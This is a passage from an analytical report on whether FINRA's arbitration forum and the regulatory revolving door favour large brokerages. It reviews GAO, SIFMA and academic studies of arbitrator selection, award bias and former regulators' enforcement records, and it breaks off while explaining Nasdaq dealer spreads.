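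## Do customers fare worse in arbitration against large brokerages?

A customer who believes her brokerage cheated her can report it to FINRA, but FINRA may not make the firm repay her. To claim compensation herself, she nearly always has to use an arbitration forum that FINRA runs. *FINRA Arbitration as Financial Regulation* (Turk, 2025) describes it as essentially the only forum for such disputes. The forum received 3,382 new cases in 2023, including disputes between firms and their own employees.

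Arbitration differs from discipline because arbitrators don't work for FINRA and mainly award compensation to customers, although they can add punitive damages. But FINRA writes the arbitration rules, subject to SEC approval, and keeps the roster of arbitrators, so the results may show whether a self-regulator's procedures favour its large members. Because customers decide which claims to bring, the results also cover disputes in which FINRA's staff might never have filed charges.

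### How the two sides choose arbitrators

Brokerages' contracts with their customers almost always require arbitration. The Supreme Court upheld such clauses in 1987 for claims under the Securities Exchange Act, reasoning that the SEC had enough authority over arbitration to ensure that customers' rights were protected.

Three arbitrators normally hear a claim of more than $100,000, and one hears most smaller claims. Under rules that took effect in 2007, a computer randomly generated three lists of ten names for each large claim. One list was of qualified chairpersons, one was of "public" arbitrators who had not recently worked in the industry, and one was of people from the industry. Each side could strike up to four names from each list, for any reason, and ranked the rest. The person with the best combined ranking on each list joined the panel. Since 2011 customers have been able to choose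 a panel with no industry member. In 2017 FINRA lengthened the lists of public arbitrators to 15 names and raised the number of strikes to six.

Arbitrators on the roster earn money only when the parties select them for a case. A typical four-day case pays between $1,200 and $2,900, according to *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025). An arbitrator who wants more work therefore has a reason to avoid decisions that would lead either side to reject her next time.

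### Results against large firms

In 2007 Daniel Solin, a lawyer for customers, and Edward O'Neal, an expert witness in cases against brokers, published *Mandatory Arbitration of Securities Disputes*, a study of awards from 1995 to 2004. They found that customers did worse against large brokerages and that customers' results had worsened overall. The share of customers who won anything fell by 15 per cent between 1999 and 2004, while the number of decided cases rose from 747 to 2,021 a year. In 1998 winners received 68 per cent of what they claimed, but from 2002 to 2004 they received about 50 per cent.

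These figures appear in SIFMA's *White Paper on Arbitration in the Securities Industry* (2007), a rebuttal from the trade association for brokerages and banks. SIFMA blames the smaller share on exaggerated claims. It reports that the amounts customers claimed rose by 300 per cent after inflation from 1998 to 2004, while awards to winners rose by 6 per cent. But if every claim had quadrupled and awards had risen by only 6 per cent, the winners' share would have fallen from 68 per cent to about 18 per cent, not 50. A few very large claims probably account for much of the increase, so exaggeration by the typical customer may explain less of the decline than SIFMA suggests.

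Older government figures also show that customers did worse against large firms. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, analysed cases that customers brought between 1992 and 1998. At that time the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange ran separate forums. GAO's *Securities Arbitration* (2000) gives the results for all firms, and for a group of large firms that belonged to both organisations and had several cases at each:

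| Forum | Customers won, all firms | Customers won, large firms |
|---|---|---|
| NASD | 54% | 44% |
| New York Stock Exchange | 45% | 41% |

The large firms accounted for a little over 31 per cent of all cases. Customers won about 53 per cent of cases overall, so they must have won about 57 per cent of those against everyone else, roughly 14 percentage points more than against the large firms.

The comparison between forums is some evidence against favouritism. The exchange's members were mostly large, established brokerages, while the NASD's included every firm that dealt with the public. If a forum favoured the firms its sponsor depended on, large firms should have done clearly better at the exchange. They did only slightly better there, and GAO found that the difference was not statistically significant. Both forums may have favoured large firms equally, but the exchange's greater dependence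 on them seems to have made little difference.

### Do large firms settle the claims they would lose?

SIFMA offers three innocent explanations for the gap. Large firms may invest more in preventing misconduct. They also employed the research analysts whose reports led to thousands of claims after the stock market crash of 2000, and customers won fewer than a third of those cases. Finally, large firms can afford to settle strong claims, which leaves arbitrators with the weak ones. Solin himself wrote that a brokerage takes a case to a hearing only when it has a reasonable chance of winning.

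An example shows how much difference settlements could make. A large firm and a small firm each face 100 claims, 70 strong and 30 weak. Arbitrators find for the customer in 80 per cent of strong cases and 20 per cent of weak ones, whatever the size of the firm. The large firm settles most of the strong claims against it, but the small firm can't afford to settle as many.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
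|---|---|---|
| Strong claims settled | 55 | 30 |
| Strong claims left for arbitrators | 15 | 40 |
| Weak claims left for arbitrators | 30 | 30 |
| Customers who win a hearing | 18 | 38 |
| Win rate at hearings | 40% | 54% |
| Customers who settle or win | 73 | 68 |

The win rates differ by 14 percentage points, about the same as the gap in GAO's figures, even though the arbitrators treat both firms identically. More of the large firm's customers also receive something.

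The number of disputes is consistent with SIFMA's account. GAO's *Securities Arbitration* (1992) found that large brokerages held about three-quarters of individual investors' accounts. If the large firms in the later study were roughly the same ones, customers of other firms took disputes to a decision about seven times as often per account as large firms' customers did. Large firms may have caused fewer disputes or settled more of them.

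The analyst claims can't be the main explanation, however, because the gap in GAO's figures predates the crash. They may have widened it later.

A rise in settlements also doesn't seem to explain the decline in win rates that O'Neal and Solin found. If settling more cases left only weak ones, win rates should have fallen as settlements rose. But in 1997, 60 per cent of cases settled, the highest share in GAO's data, and customers' win rate rose to 56 per cent from an average of 51 per cent over the previous five years. SIFMA puts the share that settled at 52 per cent in 2003, when customers were winning less often, although GAO and SIFMA may count settlements differently.

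A high settlement rate also doesn't prove that customers are treated fairly. SIFMA points out that two-thirds of claimants recovered something in 2006, through a settlement or an award. It doesn't break that figure down by firm size, and the figure would include a customer who settled a $100,000 claim for $2,000. Settlements also depend on what each side expects from a hearing. If arbitrators favoured large firms, those firms' customers would accept less to avoid a hearing, so the bias would lower settlement amounts as well as awards. To test the settlement explanation properly, a researcher would need to know how much large and small firms paid to settle similar claims.

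### Industry-run and independent forums

Comparing the industry's forums with an independent one could show whether industry sponsorship matters. GAO did this in 1992, when the American Arbitration Association, a private body outside the securities industry, still heard a fair number of these disputes. Customers won about 60 per cent of cases in both. Winners received an average of 61 per cent of their claims in the industry's forums and 57 per cent at the Association. After allowing for factors such as claim size and whether the customer had a lawyer, GAO found that the forum made no difference.

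This is useful evidence against a general bias towards the industry, but GAO did not judge the merits of individual cases and warned that its analysis "did not directly address the fairness of the arbitration process". GAO also pooled firms of all sizes when comparing forums, so an industry forum could have favoured large firms at the expense of small ones and still produced the same average.

GAO could not repeat the test in 2000 because the Association's caseload had become too small, and GAO said it could not draw conclusions about fairness from the outcomes. SIFMA's paper nevertheless cites "a 1992 GAO study, updated in 2000" for the finding of no bias, which makes the 2000 report sound like a confirmation.

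SIFMA also cites surveys of participants. In one from the late 1990s, 93 per cent said that the NASD had handled their case fairly and without bias. But only 10 to 20 per cent of participants responded, according to GAO, and SIFMA reports that just 54 per cent of the respondents were claimants. In a pilot scheme that began in 2000, only 8 of 277 customers who could choose an independent forum did so. They may have trusted the industry's forum, or chosen it because brokerages' subsidies made it cheaper.

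### Knowing whom to strike

Firms can gain an advantage from the way the two sides choose arbitrators, even if nobody at FINRA favours them. In a hypothetical $100,000 claim, the two sides receive a list of ten honest arbitrators. On the same evidence, the strictest would award the customer $30,000, the next $35,000, and so on up to $75,000 for the most generous. Each side strikes four names, and one of the remaining arbitrators is chosen at random to hear the case. A party that knows nothing about the arbitrators strikes names at random.

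| Who knows how the arbitrators tend to decide | Average award |
|---|---|
| Neither side | $52,500 |
| The firm, but only for the two most generous | $47,500 |
| The firm, for all ten | $42,500 |
| Both sides, for all ten | $52,500 |

A fully informed firm strikes the four arbitrators who would award $60,000 or more. The customer's random strikes are as likely to remove a strict arbitrator as a generous one, so the expected award is the average for the other six, $42,500. If the customer is equally informed, she strikes the four strictest, and only the two in the middle remain.

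A brokerage that faces many claims can record how each arbitrator decides, and lawyers say that firms do this. FINRA sends both sides a report on each candidate that lists previous cases, so a customer could also look up the awards and work out which arbitrators are generous. But most customers go to arbitration only once, and few would do this much research for a single dispute.

Egan and colleagues looked for this advantage in 4,699 customer disputes from 1998 to 2019. They first estimated each arbitrator's leaning with a regression that has roughly this form:

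share of claim awarded = effect of the case + effect of the place + effect of the year + effect of the arbitrator + error.

The effect of the case accounts for the type of allegation, the financial product, the amount claimed, and the adviser's experience and misconduct record, among other things. Removing this effect leaves each arbitrator's tendency to award more or less than others who hear similar cases in the same place at the same time.

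Adding the arbitrators' identities to the regression raised the share of variation in awards it explained from 19 to 55 per cent. Much of this increase is noise, because many arbitrators decided only a few cases. When Egan and colleagues assigned arbitrators to cases at random, the figure still rose to 37 per cent. Even after they shrank their estimates to remove this noise, replacing an average arbitrator with one who was one standard deviation stricter reduced the award by 14 per cent of the claim, or $33,600 on the median claim of $240,000.

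They also examined 536 cases in which they could see the original lists. Arbitrators who had given below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to be chosen than those who had given above-average awards. Differences between cases can't easily explain this, because the comparison is between arbitrators on the same random list. Settlements might explain part of it, if firms tended to settle before the hearing when they drew a generous panel, leaving mostly less generous arbitrators in the decided cases. But a rule change suggests that strikes matter. Before 2007 each side could strike as many names as it liked, and after FINRA limited strikes to four per list, the firms' advantage fell by more than half.

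Customers can reduce the disadvantage by hiring a member of the bar association for investors' lawyers. Those who did got arbitrators who typically awarded about 8 per cent more of the claim. Hiring any other lawyer made no clear difference to who heard the case.

Egan and colleagues' result on firms' experience is the important one for the question of firm size, because large brokerages face more claims and so should know more about the arbitrators than small ones do. They compared firms that had above-median experience of arbitration with the rest. After allowing for characteristics of the case and the adviser, the experienced firms' arbitrators typically awarded 0.3 percentage points less of the claim, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. They call this evidence "modest", but even that seems too strong, because the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

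Brokerages therefore seem to have an advantage over customers, but large brokerages seem to have little or no extra advantage over small ones. Small firms may hire defence lawyers who know the arbitrators just as well. A split at the median is crude, and the very largest firms might be better informed than the rest. But on this evidence, the choice of arbitrators explains little of the 14-point gap in win rates.

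### How arbitrators respond

So far the example has assumed that arbitrators award what they think is fair. But an arbitrator who would award $60,000 gets no work from firms that know her record. If she awards $54,000 instead, the firm will strike the person who awards $55,000 rather than her, and her chance of getting the case rises from zero to one in six. The person she displaced then has the same reason to award less. If arbitrators cared only about money, they would keep lowering their awards until they all awarded as little as possible.

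Egan and colleagues built a model in which arbitrators value both their fee and their sense of fairness. To estimate how arbitrators weigh the two, the researchers used the rise in awards of about 5 points after the 2007 reform. Their estimate implies that an arbitrator would lower an award by 1 per cent of the claim for an extra $100 of income. In the example, an arbitrator would dislike making a $6,000 cut as much as losing $600, so she would make it if the case paid her $1,200.

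By the model's estimates, customers receive 53 per cent of their claims on average and would receive 61 per cent if neither side influenced the choice of arbitrator. About 4.5 percentage points of the difference arise because firms know more than customers when striking candidates from the list of arbitrators. The other 3.5 arise because arbitrators award less than they believe is fair in order to get work. A single well-informed customer can avoid the first problem but not the second, because arbitrators adjust their awards to what most customers know.

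The total effect averages about $60,000 per claim, but that figure depends heavily on a few very large claims. On the median claim, 8 points would be about $19,000.

The model also predicts what would happen under different rules:

| Change from ten names and four strikes | Change in average award, as a share of the claim |
|---|---|
| Neither side influences the choice | +8 points |
| Customers know as much as firms | About +7 points |
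| 15 names, four strikes | +3.7 points |
| Ten names, six strikes | −6 points |
| 15 names, six strikes | −0.7 points |
| Double the arbitrators' pay | −6 points |
| Cut their pay by a quarter | About +1 point |

Several of these results contradict reformers' assumptions. More strikes and higher pay would help customers if they knew as much as firms, because arbitrators would then compete to be in the middle. When only firms are informed, both changes give arbitrators more reason to please firms. FINRA adopted the combination of 15 names and six strikes for public arbitrators in 2017, and the model predicts that it slightly hurt customers.

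The exact numbers deserve some caution. The model assumes that every firm is fully informed and every customer is ignorant, but the results for specialist lawyers show that some customers choose well. It also attributes the rise in awards after 2007 to the reform, though the financial crisis began at about the same time. If the crisis brought stronger claims and the regression didn't account for them, the model would overestimate how readily arbitrators change their decisions for money. Finally, it estimates only what arbitrators would have considered fair, not what customers were legally owed.

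Egan and colleagues find that the bias towards firms discourages customers from bringing good claims. The industry usually objects that rules favouring customers would encourage frivolous claims, but Egan and colleagues estimate that bringing a weak case is worth only $2,150 on average under the current rules, before the customer's costs.

Arbitrators earn nothing until the parties select them, which could give them a reason to favour the industry. SIFMA argues that they have no such reason because a decision against a firm won't keep them off future lists. That is true, but it doesn't address how the parties select arbitrators from those lists.

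### Arbitrators who also represent brokerages

An arbitrator's other work may also affect awards. *Attorneys as Arbitrators* (Choi, Fisch and Pritchard, 2010) found that lawyers who represented brokerages or brokers in other arbitrations awarded customers significantly less than other arbitrators did. It found no significant effect for lawyers who represented investors or both sides. Lawyers who work for the industry may see disputes as their clients do, or they may want more business from it. If they mainly hope to attract large clients, they should be most lenient towards large brokerages, but the overall result doesn't show whether they are.

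The same three researchers later studied NASD cases from 1998 to 2000 and found, according to Egan and colleagues, that arbitrators with industry experience awarded less, as did those whom the parties selected more often. Egan and colleagues add that, among arbitrators with industry experience, those who had faced customer complaints awarded less, while those whom a brokerage had fired awarded more.

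SIFMA cites evidence that arbitrators from the industry don't change the outcome. In 2005, panels with an industry member found for customers in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for public arbitrators sitting alone. But the panels heard larger claims, so the rates aren't comparable. A survey of dissents is more informative, and it found that public arbitrators wrote more than 70 per cent of them. A panel normally had two public members and one from the industry, so if all three were equally likely to dissent, public arbitrators would have written about 67 per cent. Industry members therefore don't seem to have disagreed with their colleagues unusually often, but the survey can't show whether they persuaded those colleagues to award less.

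### Awards that firms never pay

A customer who wins against a small firm may still get nothing. GAO surveyed customers who had won awards in 1998 and found that firms and brokers had paid nothing on 49 per cent of the awards and only part of another 12 per cent. It estimated that $129 million of the $161 million awarded that year was unpaid. Nearly all of the unpaid awards came from the NASD's forum, and most were against brokerages that had gone out of business. GAO did not report the size of these firms, but most were presumably small, since it attributed the problem partly to firms with too little capital.

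Unpaid awards could easily outweigh the difference in win rates. If customers win 43 per cent of cases against large firms and 57 per cent against others, and winners receive the same share of their claims, a customer should expect awards about a third higher against the other firms. But if large firms always pay, that advantage disappears if the other firms fail to pay a quarter of what they owe. In 1998, about 80 per cent of the total awarded went unpaid.

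The NASD did not routinely check whether firms had paid arbitration awards. When customers complained, it suspended the firms responsible and often recovered the money. Turk explains that FINRA can still impose sanctions for an unpaid award, including a ban from the industry. Such sanctions seriously threaten a brokerage that wants to stay in business, but not one that has already closed.

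## Do regulators who may later work for large firms go easier on them?

Arbitrators need the parties' approval to get their next case, and a regulator's staff may feel similar pressure about their next job. A FINRA lawyer can leave for a brokerage or for a law firm that defends brokerages. Such movement between regulator and industry is called the revolving door. Lisa Colone, the former FINRA lawyer who commented on the rise in cases against small firms, now works for a law firm. In an early draft of his study, Gadinis suggested the revolving door as a reason for the SEC's milder treatment of big brokerages, but testing this requires data on officials' careers.

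### Two predictions

Officials may be lenient to please firms that might hire them, a hypothesis economists call rent-seeking or quid pro quo. If this is right, staff who later join the industry should have been more lenient than staff who stay, especially toward the firms that hire them.

The other hypothesis is that employers want skill and knowledge of the rules, and that officials best show both by enforcing the rules aggressively. Economists call this the human capital or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis. It predicts that staff who later join the industry will have tougher enforcement records. A drawback for the public is that officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules also gain from making the rules complicated.

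The prospect of an industry job could make regulators either easier or harder on large firms. At the end of 2025, large firms were 5 per cent of FINRA's members but employed about 85 per cent of registered representatives. If jobs for former regulators are spread in roughly the same way, officials who are lenient towards possible employers will mostly be lenient towards large firms. But a case against a large firm is also the best opportunity to show skill, because beating a big bank's lawyers impresses more people than beating a ten-person brokerage's. Officials who want to impress employers could therefore be harder on large firms.

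### Evidence of stricter enforcement

The most detailed test, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31 per cent had left for private law firms and 11 per cent for other employers.

The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They ignored whether the SEC won or settled, because 93 per cent of cases settled and a settlement can be harsh or mild.

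Lawyers who left the SEC for law firms had much the same enforcement records as the other lawyers, except that they obtained higher damages in cases where the SEC collected any. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. A modest increase in the new employer's specialisation, roughly from one defence case in the sample to two, was associated with 28 per cent higher damages where there were any. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8 per cent more likely, and a charge against the chief executive 7.4 per cent more likely. Across the sample, the likelihood of criminal proceedings was about 45 per cent, and that of a charge against the chief executive was about 54 per cent.

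This fits the human capital hypothesis, since the firms with the most use for SEC experience hired the toughest lawyers. However, the estimates are not very robust. The result for chief executives narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the result for damages loses significance when the researchers measure a law firm's prestige instead of its specialisation. Talented lawyers may also get both better results and better jobs without trying to impress anyone. The findings held after controlling for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. Under either explanation, the lawyers who left for specialist firms weren't generally lenient.

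There were some signs of leniency in particular situations:

- Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, were less likely to have criminal proceedings accompany their cases.
- Companies paid lower damages when their law firms employed more former SEC lawyers.
- Lawyers were less likely to charge a chief executive in their last year at the SEC. But when the researchers compared 15 lawyers' last-year cases with their own earlier ones, they found no difference.

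The result on former SEC lawyers could matter for firm size, because large companies can presumably afford law firms that employ more of them. But deHaan and colleagues found no sign that more prestigious law firms obtained milder outcomes for their clients. This is some evidence against the idea that large companies do better simply because they hire better lawyers, although prestige is a rough measure of skill.

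They also tested whether ambitious lawyers treated companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, differently from others, and found no consistent difference. This is the study's most direct test of whether firm size matters, but they mention it only in a footnote and give no figures. The test also compares large companies only with other listed companies, not with tiny ones.

The lawyers who left for law firms had, on average, worked on cases against companies that were smaller and more likely to be delisted from the stock exchange. The researchers controlled for this when they compared outcomes, but nobody knows why the cases differed. Managers may have assigned them that way, or the lawyers may have avoided large companies. The SEC doesn't disclose which investigations it dropped, so the data would not show whether a lawyer went easy on a large company by dropping an investigation.

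The researchers looked for such leniency indirectly. The SEC can hardly avoid bringing a case over a heavily publicised scandal, so a lenient lawyer would have to go easy on the penalties instead. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms were no more lenient in these cases. This makes widespread favouritism less likely, but it is little evidence about cases that never reached the newspapers.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, doubts that such statistics can detect subtle influence. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* gives the example of Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement. For a year, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of his new firm's clients, but he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. A study of trial lawyers wouldn't capture his work in either job.

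Evidence from bank regulators is broader but less precise. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for a federal or state banking regulator. It compares moves between regulators and the private sector with the number of severe orders against banks, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, in each state and year from 1988.

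Slightly more officials left for the private sector when and where enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have left if officials held back to win jobs. Many more people also joined the regulators at those times, and the estimated effect on arrivals was about six times the effect on departures. Lucca and colleagues think people may join to learn complicated new rules and leave when that knowledge is most valuable. They also cite research by Agarwal and co-authors showing that state regulators lose more staff to the private sector when they give banks harsher ratings.

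They call their own test "admittedly naïve", and its main weakness is that it counts the people who leave but doesn't show how each of them behaved. If three of a hundred examiners left in a quiet year and four in a strict one, the totals would be the same even if those four were the most lenient examiners in the office. Their enforcement results also don't distinguish between large and small banks.

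Their data do show that regulators now leave sooner, which makes the next job a more immediate concern. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. People with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others. Whatever effect job prospects have on regulators' work, it now applies to more of the staff at any one time.

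Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, describe the research on SEC staff as inconclusive and argue that the greater risk of capture may lie with the heads of its divisions rather than with lawyers and examiners. But Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and the private sector issued more regulation, made it more complex and enforced it more strictly. This doesn't prove that job prospects made them strict, because people who move back and forth may differ from career officials in other ways.

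### Evidence of leniency

The clearest contrary result comes from insurance. Each US state has a commissioner with considerable discretion in overseeing whether insurers can pay their claims. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) found that 38 per cent of commissioners worked in the insurance industry after their terms. While in office, these commissioners had been more lenient in several aspects of solvency regulation. Insurers in their states overstated their financial strength by up to 10 per cent during the 2008 crisis, and the paper estimates that customers could be overpaying by as much as $27 billion a year.

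An earlier study by Grace and Phillips found a weaker effect on the prices insurers charge. According to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, they described commissioners who later joined the industry as "mildly lenient" in setting rates. The effect was largest among commissioners who sought higher political office, perhaps because they wanted the industry's support in a campaign.

*Revolving Doors and Regulatory Capture* (2018), a column reprinted by Naked Capitalism, reports that US patent examiners grant considerably more patents to the firms that later hire them. The researchers who wrote it consider capture the most likely explanation, and found that the leniency lowered the quality of the patents. This evidence is closer to the suspicion about large brokerages than a comparison of officials who leave with those who stay, because it covers how examiners treat their own future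 employers.

Two older findings suggest that leniency may appear late in a person's tenure. Lucca and colleagues cite a study in which US communications commissioners who later joined the industry shifted their votes in its favour during their final year in office. deHaan and colleagues cite research in which credit analysts who moved to companies they had rated were generally tough raters, except in the year before they left.

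### Why the results differ

| Study | What the officials decide | Where they go next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | How to pursue companies already charged | Law firms | Tougher, if they join specialist firms |
| Lucca and colleagues | Severe orders against banks | Private sector | Slightly more leave when enforcement is intense |
| Duchin and Wang | Rules and enforcement | Private sector | Stricter |
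| Tenekedjieva | Whether insurers are financially sound | Insurance industry | More lenient |
| Naked Capitalism | Whether to grant a firm's patent | Firms whose applications they handled | More lenient towards the future employer |

Part of the difference probably comes from who does the hiring. A law firm isn't the company under investigation, and strict enforcement brings it more clients. No SEC lawyer in the sample joined a law firm they had litigated against, and only four joined one that had ever defended a case alongside a firm they had litigated against. An insurer, by contrast, benefits directly if the commissioner overlooks a shortfall in its accounts.

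Officials also differ in how much they decide alone and out of public view. SEC trial lawyers usually work in teams, on cases where the agency has already decided to bring charges, and the result is public. An insurance commissioner can accept an optimistic valuation without outsiders noticing. An official risks little by being lenient in such a decision, and being strict would do little for their reputation.

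Comparing officials' overall records can also hide favouritism towards a particular firm. Suppose an official handles 95 cases against various firms and five against a bank she hopes to join. She recommends charges in 60 of the 95 but only one of the five, while her colleagues recommend charges in half of their cases. Her overall rate is 61 per cent, so she looks strict compared with them. Yet she is about three times as likely to recommend charges in a case against another firm as in one against the bank. Only the patent study compares how the same official treats different firms.

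Job prospects may make officials stricter in public cases and in general, but more lenient in private decisions about a firm that might hire them. This could reconcile most of the results, but nobody has tested both effects in a single agency. Differences between insurance, banking and patents could also explain some of the conflict.

### Do large firms hire more former regulators, and gain more from them?

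Large financial firms hire former regulators. Brezis and Cariolle studied the 20 biggest diversified US banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge, connections and influence that officials gain in office. Their model predicts that this gives the leading banks higher profits than their rivals. The findings suggest that the most valuable former officials tend to go to the largest firms, though the study didn't cover small brokerages.

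Other counts are harder to interpret. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2024) cites an estimate that 31 per cent of 994 listed financial firms had at least one director or senior executive from a financial regulator. A bank with fifty senior executives is more likely to have a former regulator among them than a firm with five, even if neither prefers to hire them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes 495 officials who joined S&P 500 companies. Only 128 stayed in the sector they had worked in before, although such moves were more common in finance and defence. Most joined boards, and a significant number became chief legal or compliance officers. S&P 500 companies are all large, so these figures don't show how often small companies hire former officials.

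The estimate of 31 per cent comes from *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017), which also has the best evidence on what firms gain from hiring former regulators. From 2001 to 2015, Shive and Forster followed executives who had worked for FINRA, the SEC or four other US regulators. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 per cent relative to its industry, and by 0.8 per cent when the hire was a director or one of the top three executives. Other changes among the top three brought no such gain.

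Investors might expect regulatory favours or better management, and Shive and Forster think better management is the likelier explanation. In the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average, and firms also reduced their debt relative to their assets. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lower fines or less regulatory activity in the two years before and after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, so they conclude that any favours firms receive are "not flagrant". An examiner's decision to send a private warning would not appear in their data.

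These results are averages across firms and don't compare firms by size. If hiring a former regulator raised every firm's value by the same percentage, a bank worth $50 billion might gain $300 million while a brokerage worth $500 million gained $3 million. The bank could then outbid the brokerage for the same person. Large firms could therefore end up with most of the useful former regulators even if regulators did nothing to favour them.

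The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies and reports deficiencies in their work. The four biggest audit firms have hired more and more PCAOB employees, especially since 2010, according to George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024).

Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that large audit firms hired more PCAOB staff after inspections that had found more deficiencies. Firms that hired more of these staff had fewer deficiencies in later years, but not in the year the new employees arrived. The delay could mean that former inspectors gradually improve a firm's audits, or that they teach the firm what inspectors look for. Either would give large firms an advantage over small ones that couldn't afford to hire them, even if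 no inspector was lenient.

KPMG, one of the Big Four audit firms, hired PCAOB staff as part of a scheme to learn in advance which audits the board would inspect. The scheme led to several convictions and a $50 million fine, as POGO recounts. Because KPMG could prepare for the inspections, it could benefit without anyone at the regulator going easy on its mistakes. Tests of whether a self-regulator's penalties are lenient can therefore miss the most useful thing its former staff bring to a firm, which is inside information.

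### FINRA's own staff

None of these studies links the careers of individual FINRA employees to the sanctions they sought. Shive and Forster come closest, but they combine former FINRA staff with people from five other agencies. Most of their evidence of lower risk is stronger for former bank regulators than for people from FINRA, the SEC and the commodities regulator, so the case that firms hire former FINRA staff for their skill in managing risk is weaker than the overall averages suggest. POGO's reports don't link FINRA careers to sanctions either. *Dangerous Liaisons* describes how former SEC employees help companies counter investigations and soften enforcement, and POGO's work on auditors is about the PCAOB.

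FINRA restricts what its former staff may do. Under its *9910. Post-Employment Conflict of Interest Restrictions; Nonpublic Information*, a former officer may not contact FINRA for one year after leaving to influence an official decision on someone else's behalf, unless FINRA grants an exception. Former employees also face a permanent restriction on matters they worked on and a two-year restriction on specific cases that were under their responsibility during their last year. They may not misuse confidential information. Separate rules, described in FINRA's *Revolving Door Rules*, limit former officers' appearances before FINRA's adjudicators and their work as expert witnesses.

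FINRA modelled the newer restrictions on those for former SEC employees, according to an SEC notice (2018). Its earlier rules covered only former officers' appearances and expert testimony in FINRA proceedings, for one year. None of these rules stops an employee from joining a firm she has just examined. They mainly limit whom former staff may contact and what they may disclose, so they do little about an examiner who has already been lenient in the hope of a job offer.

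The Dodd-Frank Act requires GAO to evaluate the SEC's oversight of ten aspects of FINRA every three years, including FINRA's policies on the hiring of its former employees by firms it regulates. GAO reported in 2012 that the SEC had asked FINRA for records of former employees and their new employers before inspecting its district offices. The SEC carried out 29 of these inspections from 2005 to 2010 but documented a review of such hiring in only three reports.

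According to GAO's *SEC's Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), none of the 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes that the SEC began in the 2021 to 2023 fiscal years covered the issue. An inspection that the SEC began earlier and completed in 2023 did cover it, but its findings aren't public because GAO left out details that the SEC considered sensitive.

The records the SEC requested could support a much better test. A researcher could match former employees with the examinations and cases they handled, then compare how each one treated their eventual employer with how they treated other firms of similar size. Examiners' decisions would probably be the most informative. FINRA's trial lawyers resemble the SEC's, and many presumably leave for law firms. Its examiners are more like patent examiners because they deal with one firm at a time. Their decisions to refer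 a violation or let it go with a warning usually stay private, so published fines may not show whether job prospects soften FINRA's treatment of large firms.

### From the industry into the regulator

Regulators also hire from the industry. They need people who understand how a trading desk or a compliance department works, and most of those people learned it there. An opinion article on Lexology (2018) defends FINRA's practice of hiring managers from the securities industry, arguing that nobody can properly regulate what they don't understand. An examiner who has priced bonds for a living should spot an overcharge more quickly than one without that experience.

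Regulators hired from industry may overlook problems in their former firms' work. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes research on SEC accountants who used to work for big audit firms. One who came from Deloitte, for example, was less likely to detect an error in a company's accounts if Deloitte had audited them. The accountants may trust methods they once used themselves. They had no financial stake and no continuing relationship with their old firm, so this isn't an exchange of favours. The bias fades as they gain experience at the regulator.

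deHaan and colleagues found no such effect among SEC trial lawyers. In a smaller sample of 195 observations, each pairing a lawyer with a case, 141 involved lawyers who had come from private law firms. Their results did not differ systematically from those of other lawyers. Again, the type of decision may explain the contrast. A lawyer handling a public case knows what the company is accused of, whereas an accountant who overlooks an error doesn't know that there was anything to find.

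A bias towards former employers would mostly benefit large firms, even if it had nothing to do with size, because most people in the industry have worked at large firms. Suppose FINRA hired 1,000 people at random from the 640,000 registered representatives. The average large firm, with about 3,500 representatives, would have five or six former employees at FINRA, while only about one small firm in thirty would have any. If each recruit overlooked some of a former employer's violations, FINRA would miss more violations at large firms, even though none of its staff meant to favour them.

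## What do stock exchanges, lawyers, accountants and other self-regulators show?

Most research on unequal discipline starts from published penalties, so it misses the cases that a self-regulator never opened. Government investigators can look for those cases too. In late 1994 the SEC's staff began investigating the NASD, FINRA's predecessor. They went through thousands of hours of traders' recorded phone calls, took testimony from NASD officials and committee members, and analysed more than a year of trading data. The SEC's August 1996 report is probably the clearest account of powerful members influencing a self-regulator's discipline.

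The NASD regulated brokerages and also owned Nasdaq, a stock market that began as its for-profit subsidiary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nasdaq's Pursuit of Exchange Status and an Initial Public Offering*. At the end of 1995 Nasdaq had 512 registered market makers, dealers that stand ready to buy and sell a stock at the prices they display. That was about 6 per cent of the roughly 8,500 brokerages the SEC counted in its annual report for 1996.

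### The Nasdaq pricing convention

A market maker displays a bid, the price at which it will buy, and a higher ask, the price at which it will sell. If one dealer bids $20.00 and asks $20.75, and another bids $20.50 and asks $21.25, each has a spread of 75 cents. But customers usually trade at the best displayed prices, here selling at $20.50 and buying at $20.75, so the spread they face is 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250.

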